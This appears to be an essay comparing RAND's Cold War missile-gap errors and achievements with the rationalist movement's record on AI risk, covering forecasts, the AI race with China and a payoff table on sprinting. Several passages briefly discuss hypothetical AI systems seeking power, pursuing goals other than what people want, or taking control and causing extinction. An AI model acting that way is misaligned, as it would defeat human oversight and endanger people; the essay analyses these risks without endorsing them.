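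American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test ranges but could not cover the whole country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all twenty-four U-2 flights together. One photograph could reveal a missile base, but to show that there were no others, analysts needed pictures of nearly everywhere a base might be. Over the next year many suspected sites turned out to be something else or barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff. The first Soviet missile worked, but it was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one.

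Ellsberg remembered the September 1961 estimate as four Soviet long-range missiles against about forty American ones. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of the estimate, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and Air Force intelligence still insisted on about 50. Ellsberg's figure of four matches the CIA's later count. The agencies also credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had built many missiles, but nearly all of them could not reach the United States.

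The photographs and the satellites stayed secret even from most people at RAND, but the conclusion got out much faster. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara had decided that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just campaigned on the opposite claim. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap, printed the gist of the September estimate four days after it was finished. In October Gilpatric gave a speech about American superiority. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he explains that the administration wanted to warn the Soviets over Berlin and gain its allies' support.

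A RAND analyst could therefore read in the newspaper that he had been wrong but could not see the evidence. Ellsberg recalled that most of his colleagues questioned the new estimate and carried on much as before for some time.

### RAND's share of the error

RAND did not produce the forecasts, and its main argument did not depend on the Soviets having more missiles than the Americans. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) found that a surprise attack could cripple American bombers even if the Soviets had fewer weapons than intelligence officers expected. RAND's analysts thought that a large but unprotected bomber force would invite an attack, because the Soviets could win only by striking first. They recommended better warning, shelters and spare airfields, which would cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on its bombers and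 their defence. These were sensible precautions, and they threatened the Soviet Union much less than a thousand new missiles would.

The Gaither Report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), was more alarming. Eisenhower had appointed the committee that wrote it under Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board, and many of its proposals matched RAND's. The report warned that by 1959 American bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles. It recommended that the government spend an extra $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defence over five years. Kaplan points out that neither the committee nor RAND's analysts knew how the prediction of 500 missiles had come about.

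RAND erred by relying on its client, the Air Force, for estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The CIA stopped sending the joint estimate to contractors after 1958, just before the Army and Navy began to dissent, and from then on RAND received only the Air Force's figures. Its analysts tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, which seemed low compared with a forecast of 500, but they did not know that other agencies expected about 50. In 1957 an Air Force panel had assumed that the Soviets would aim three missiles at each bomber base. At that rate, 150 missiles could attack 50 bases, but four could attack only one.

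RAND's analysts also assumed, like nearly everyone in American intelligence, including the CIA's sceptics, that the Soviets would build a force able to disarm the United States as soon as they could. The Soviets had several years to try and chose not to. Ellsberg thought this mattered more than the numbers, because it suggested that the Soviets weren't seeking world conquest as Hitler had.

The discovery hardly slowed the American build-up. The Air Force had asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles, then for 2,000, and McNamara settled on 1,000. Ellsberg told Truthdig that McNamara thought 400 would be plenty but feared impeachment if he bought fewer than 1,000. When an interagency group reviewed the new estimate, it considered whether American forces were still adequate, but not whether they were too large. The missile gap made it easier to win support for these weapons, but the Air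 Force and its supporters in Congress wanted them anyway.

### Linear programming, networks and satellites

RAND's mathematics has held up much better than its fears about missiles. One of RAND's specialities was linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. Suppose a workshop earns $3 for each engine it repairs and $2 for each pump. An engine takes two hours of labour and one hour of machine time, and a pump takes one hour of each. With 100 hours of labour and 80 of machine time, the workshop could repair 50 engines and earn $150, or 80 pumps and earn $160. Its best plan is to repair 20 engines and 60 pumps, which earns $180 and uses all the labour and machine time.

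The possible plans for two products can be drawn on a graph, and one of the corners is always a best plan. Real problems may have thousands of products and too many corners to check. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised for the Air Force in 1947, moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Dantzig joined RAND in 1952. Two years later he and his colleagues Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used linear programming to find a tour of forty-nine American cities and prove that none of the roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ others was shorter. Airlines and delivery companies still use descendants of these methods.

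Paul Baran, an engineer who joined RAND in 1959, worked on how commanders could communicate after a nuclear attack. Long-distance calls passed through so few exchanges that a handful of bombs could disable the network. Baran proposed a mesh with no centre, in which computers would split each message into blocks and send each block by any route that still worked. If three independent routes each have an even chance of surviving, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will. He published most of the design openly in 1964. Engineers at AT&T, which ran the telephone system, told him it could not work. The British computer scientist Donald Davies soon had the same idea independently and named it packet switching, and the internet now depends on it.

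RAND helped disprove the missile gap. In November 1957, the month of the Gaither Report, RAND analysts Merton Davies and Amrom Katz recommended small satellites that would drop their film back to earth, as Corona later did. Bird and Bird list Arthur Raymond, who was by then at RAND, as a member of the panel that concluded in September 1961 that the Soviets had no more than twenty-five working launch pads.

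Baran's network came from the same fear of surprise attack as RAND's worst overestimates, so a group can do excellent work on a threat it exaggerates. AT&T's engineers knew far more about telephones than Baran did but wrongly dismissed his design, which is a reason not to assume that outside experts know better.

### The AI that arrived

Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning about superhuman AI in the early 2000s, when most AI researchers thought the subject was silly or at least very premature. Alan Turing had already raised the possibility of machines taking control in 1951, and the mathematician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But the rationalists kept working on the problem when doing so didn't help anyone's career. As late as 2015, Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In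 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The rationalists were much less successful at predicting what kind of AI would arrive. Yudkowsky originally hoped to design a mind whose workings he understood. MIRI's later research, including its work on programs that prove things about each other, treated an AI as an ideal reasoner with a definite goal. Engineers instead build today's language models by training a huge neural network to predict text, then adjusting its behaviour with more training. Nobody writes down the network's goals or fully understands how it works, and very little of MIRI's mathematics applies to it.

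In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small team with a few deep insights might build an AI that quickly overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller contributions, with no project far ahead of the others. The enormous budgets and close competition of recent years look more like what Hanson predicted. But he also thought human-level machines were probably much further away and more likely to come from scanning human brains.

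Yudkowsky can reply that learned models make his worry more serious. He always doubted that anyone could give a machine exactly the right goals, and now builders can't read the goals their machines have. His critics answer that language models interpret people's instructions far more sensibly than the machines in his early examples. Both points are fair, since a system can accurately represent what people want and still pursue something else.

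At least one writer in the rationalists' circle saw the importance of scale early. In 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that neural networks would keep getting more capable as they got bigger. MIRI's theorists had missed this, but readers on LessWrong took Branwen's argument seriously.

### Forecasts of capability and of extinction

In 2021 and 2022 several groups estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent and Paul Christiano said 8 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts said 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was the closest,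 although he too had thought this outcome unlikely. By Bayes' rule, this one result favours his view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about seven.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the length of software task an AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Measured by the time a skilled human would need, it had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. *AI 2027* had predicted somewhat faster progress than this, but it was much closer than any forecast that AI would stall.

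Expert panels still give later dates for broader abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the latest improvements. Requiring success in every occupation also makes a great difference, because an AI that surpassed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants in 2028 would fail the test until it also surpassed the best therapists.

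Someone can be right about AI's capabilities and still be wrong about extinction. Joe Carlsmith's risk estimate of about 5 per cent, for example, included a 65 per cent chance that people would be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070. Raising that chance alone to certainty brings his total to only about 8 per cent. The rest depends on whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, which the results of a mathematics contest can't settle. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' poor guess about the Olympiad is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less, but it is very weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

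### Did the warnings start the race?

The rationalists may have helped to bring about the dangerous AI they feared. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes this charge, citing early investments in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn and by Peter Thiel, whose investment began with a meeting at a MIRI event. In 2015 Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the dangers of AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and within months they were among the founders of OpenAI. From that year on, effective altruist conferences let AI companies speak and recruit. Transformer's *Book Review*, on the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, had been an avid reader of Yudkowsky.

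Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether their publicity might speed up AI. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this risk. This is a hostile critic's memory of private conversations, but it is easy to believe because the argument is easy to think of.

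The rationalists more clearly influenced who founded the AI companies than when powerful AI arrived. In 2012, Hinton's group in Toronto produced the result that persuaded industry to invest in neural networks, and in 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither group needed Yudkowsky's encouragement, and without him someone else might have funded DeepMind a year or two later.

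Safety research may have done more to speed up AI development. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. They hoped to make AI do what people wanted, and their method later helped turn an erratic text predictor into ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people would use. It is hard to say whether they should have withheld the method, since it also makes models less likely to help criminals.

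### Belfield's warning

Belfield feared that people who worry about AI would one day back a sprint to build it against a rival who wasn't sprinting. One of his precedents was the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project after learning, late in 1944, that there was no German bomb to deter. Belfield's other precedent was the missile gap, which he thought had brought American missiles forward by about five years. This is probably an overestimate, because the United States had made Atlas an urgent programme by 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap.

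Belfield thought the most likely mistake would be an American crash project to beat a Chinese one. He suggested it might cost 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Private companies have already spent well beyond that. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, more than 1 per cent of American GDP, much of it for AI. They are mainly racing one another, so their rivals are known to exist.

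Chinese companies are competing too. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and its founder has said he wants to build artificial general intelligence. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, though they were some months behind the leading American systems. There is no public sign, however, of a state crash programme to build superhuman AI. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. *AI 2027* predicted a national effort for mid-2026, but none had visibly begun by August 2026. A secret programme might leave few traces, so anyone trying to rule one out faces the same difficulty as the CIA did in 1960.

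American officials have acted without waiting for proof. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme for artificial general intelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

People who came to AI through the rationalists or effective altruism disagree sharply about whether the United States should try to stay ahead of China in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that it must stay well ahead and that the government would end up running the effort. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to deny China advanced chips so that democracies can keep their lead. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would stop everyone from developing more advanced AI. Under their proposal, an international authority would monitor any cluster with more computing power than eight of the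 best chips of 2024, and governments would be prepared to bomb data centres that broke the rules.

Some invented numbers help to explain why they disagree. This table gives the expected harm to the world from each combination of choices:

| | Rival is not sprinting | Rival is sprinting |
|---|---|---|
| **You sprint** | 10 | 10 |
| **You hold back** | 4 | 30 |

With these numbers, sprinting is the better choice if you think there is more than a 23 per cent chance that your rival is sprinting. If a rival's victory would be only slightly worse than your own, so that the 30 became 12, you would need to be more than 75 per cent sure. If superhuman AI would be equally deadly whoever built it, the 30 would become 10 and sprinting would never be the better choice. Aschenbrenner's view resembles the first case and Yudkowsky's the last. Belfield wanted people to be highly confident that a rival was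 sprinting before they joined in, which makes most sense in the middle case. The table also assumes that your sprint has no effect on your rival. If it would provoke your rival to sprint, the case for holding back is stronger.

Belfield's warning has come partly true. Some safety-minded people support a race with China, and the evidence that China's government is racing towards superhuman AI is thin. But many of the people he was addressing, including the best-known rationalist, oppose the race.

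### Who avoided the errors at the time

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth about Soviet missiles, using the same data as the Air Force. They also had a motive to estimate low, because a smaller Soviet force would leave less reason to spend the defence budget on the Air Force. Navy intelligence had a poor record too, as its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The Navy's estimate may have been right only because it tended to guess low, so RAND's analysts would have had some reason to distrust it even if they had seen it in full.

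Eisenhower had a better reason for his doubts. When the talk of a missile gap began, he asked his aide Andrew Goodpaster to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates, talked to intelligence officers, and found that the estimates had rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. This check required a clearance but no special knowledge of missiles. RAND had received the joint estimates until 1958 and could have done much the same. Some people inside the intelligence agencies were sceptical too. *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, a CIA memo from about the end of 1959, complained that people who feared the gap "ascribe perfection to the Russians and imperfection to ourselves".

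Newspaper columnists and Democratic senators, who were well outside RAND's closed culture, believed in the missile gap as firmly as RAND did. That culture therefore probably didn't make the original error more likely, but it did make the error harder to correct. RAND's analysts got their figures from one client, the Air Force, shared its contempt for the rival services, and had spent years on work that assumed the gap was real.

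The rationalists' record is more mixed. Neural-network researchers better predicted how AI would be built, having worked on the approach for decades while much of their field dismissed it. Few of them foresaw how quickly it would progress, and Hinton said in 2023 that until recently he had thought human-level AI was thirty to fifty years away or more. Landau-Taylor saw in 2013 that publicity might speed up AI, but the people he warned saw this too, so they can't blame their isolation for ignoring the risk. In January 2025 he wrote that there was no reason to think superintelligence was coming soon, a claim that has become much harder to defend.

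The rationalists' insularity probably did the most damage to MIRI's research. If MIRI had employed a few experienced neural-network researchers in 2013, it might have avoided years of work on the wrong kind of AI. But most such researchers at the time would have advised MIRI to stop worrying about superhuman AI.
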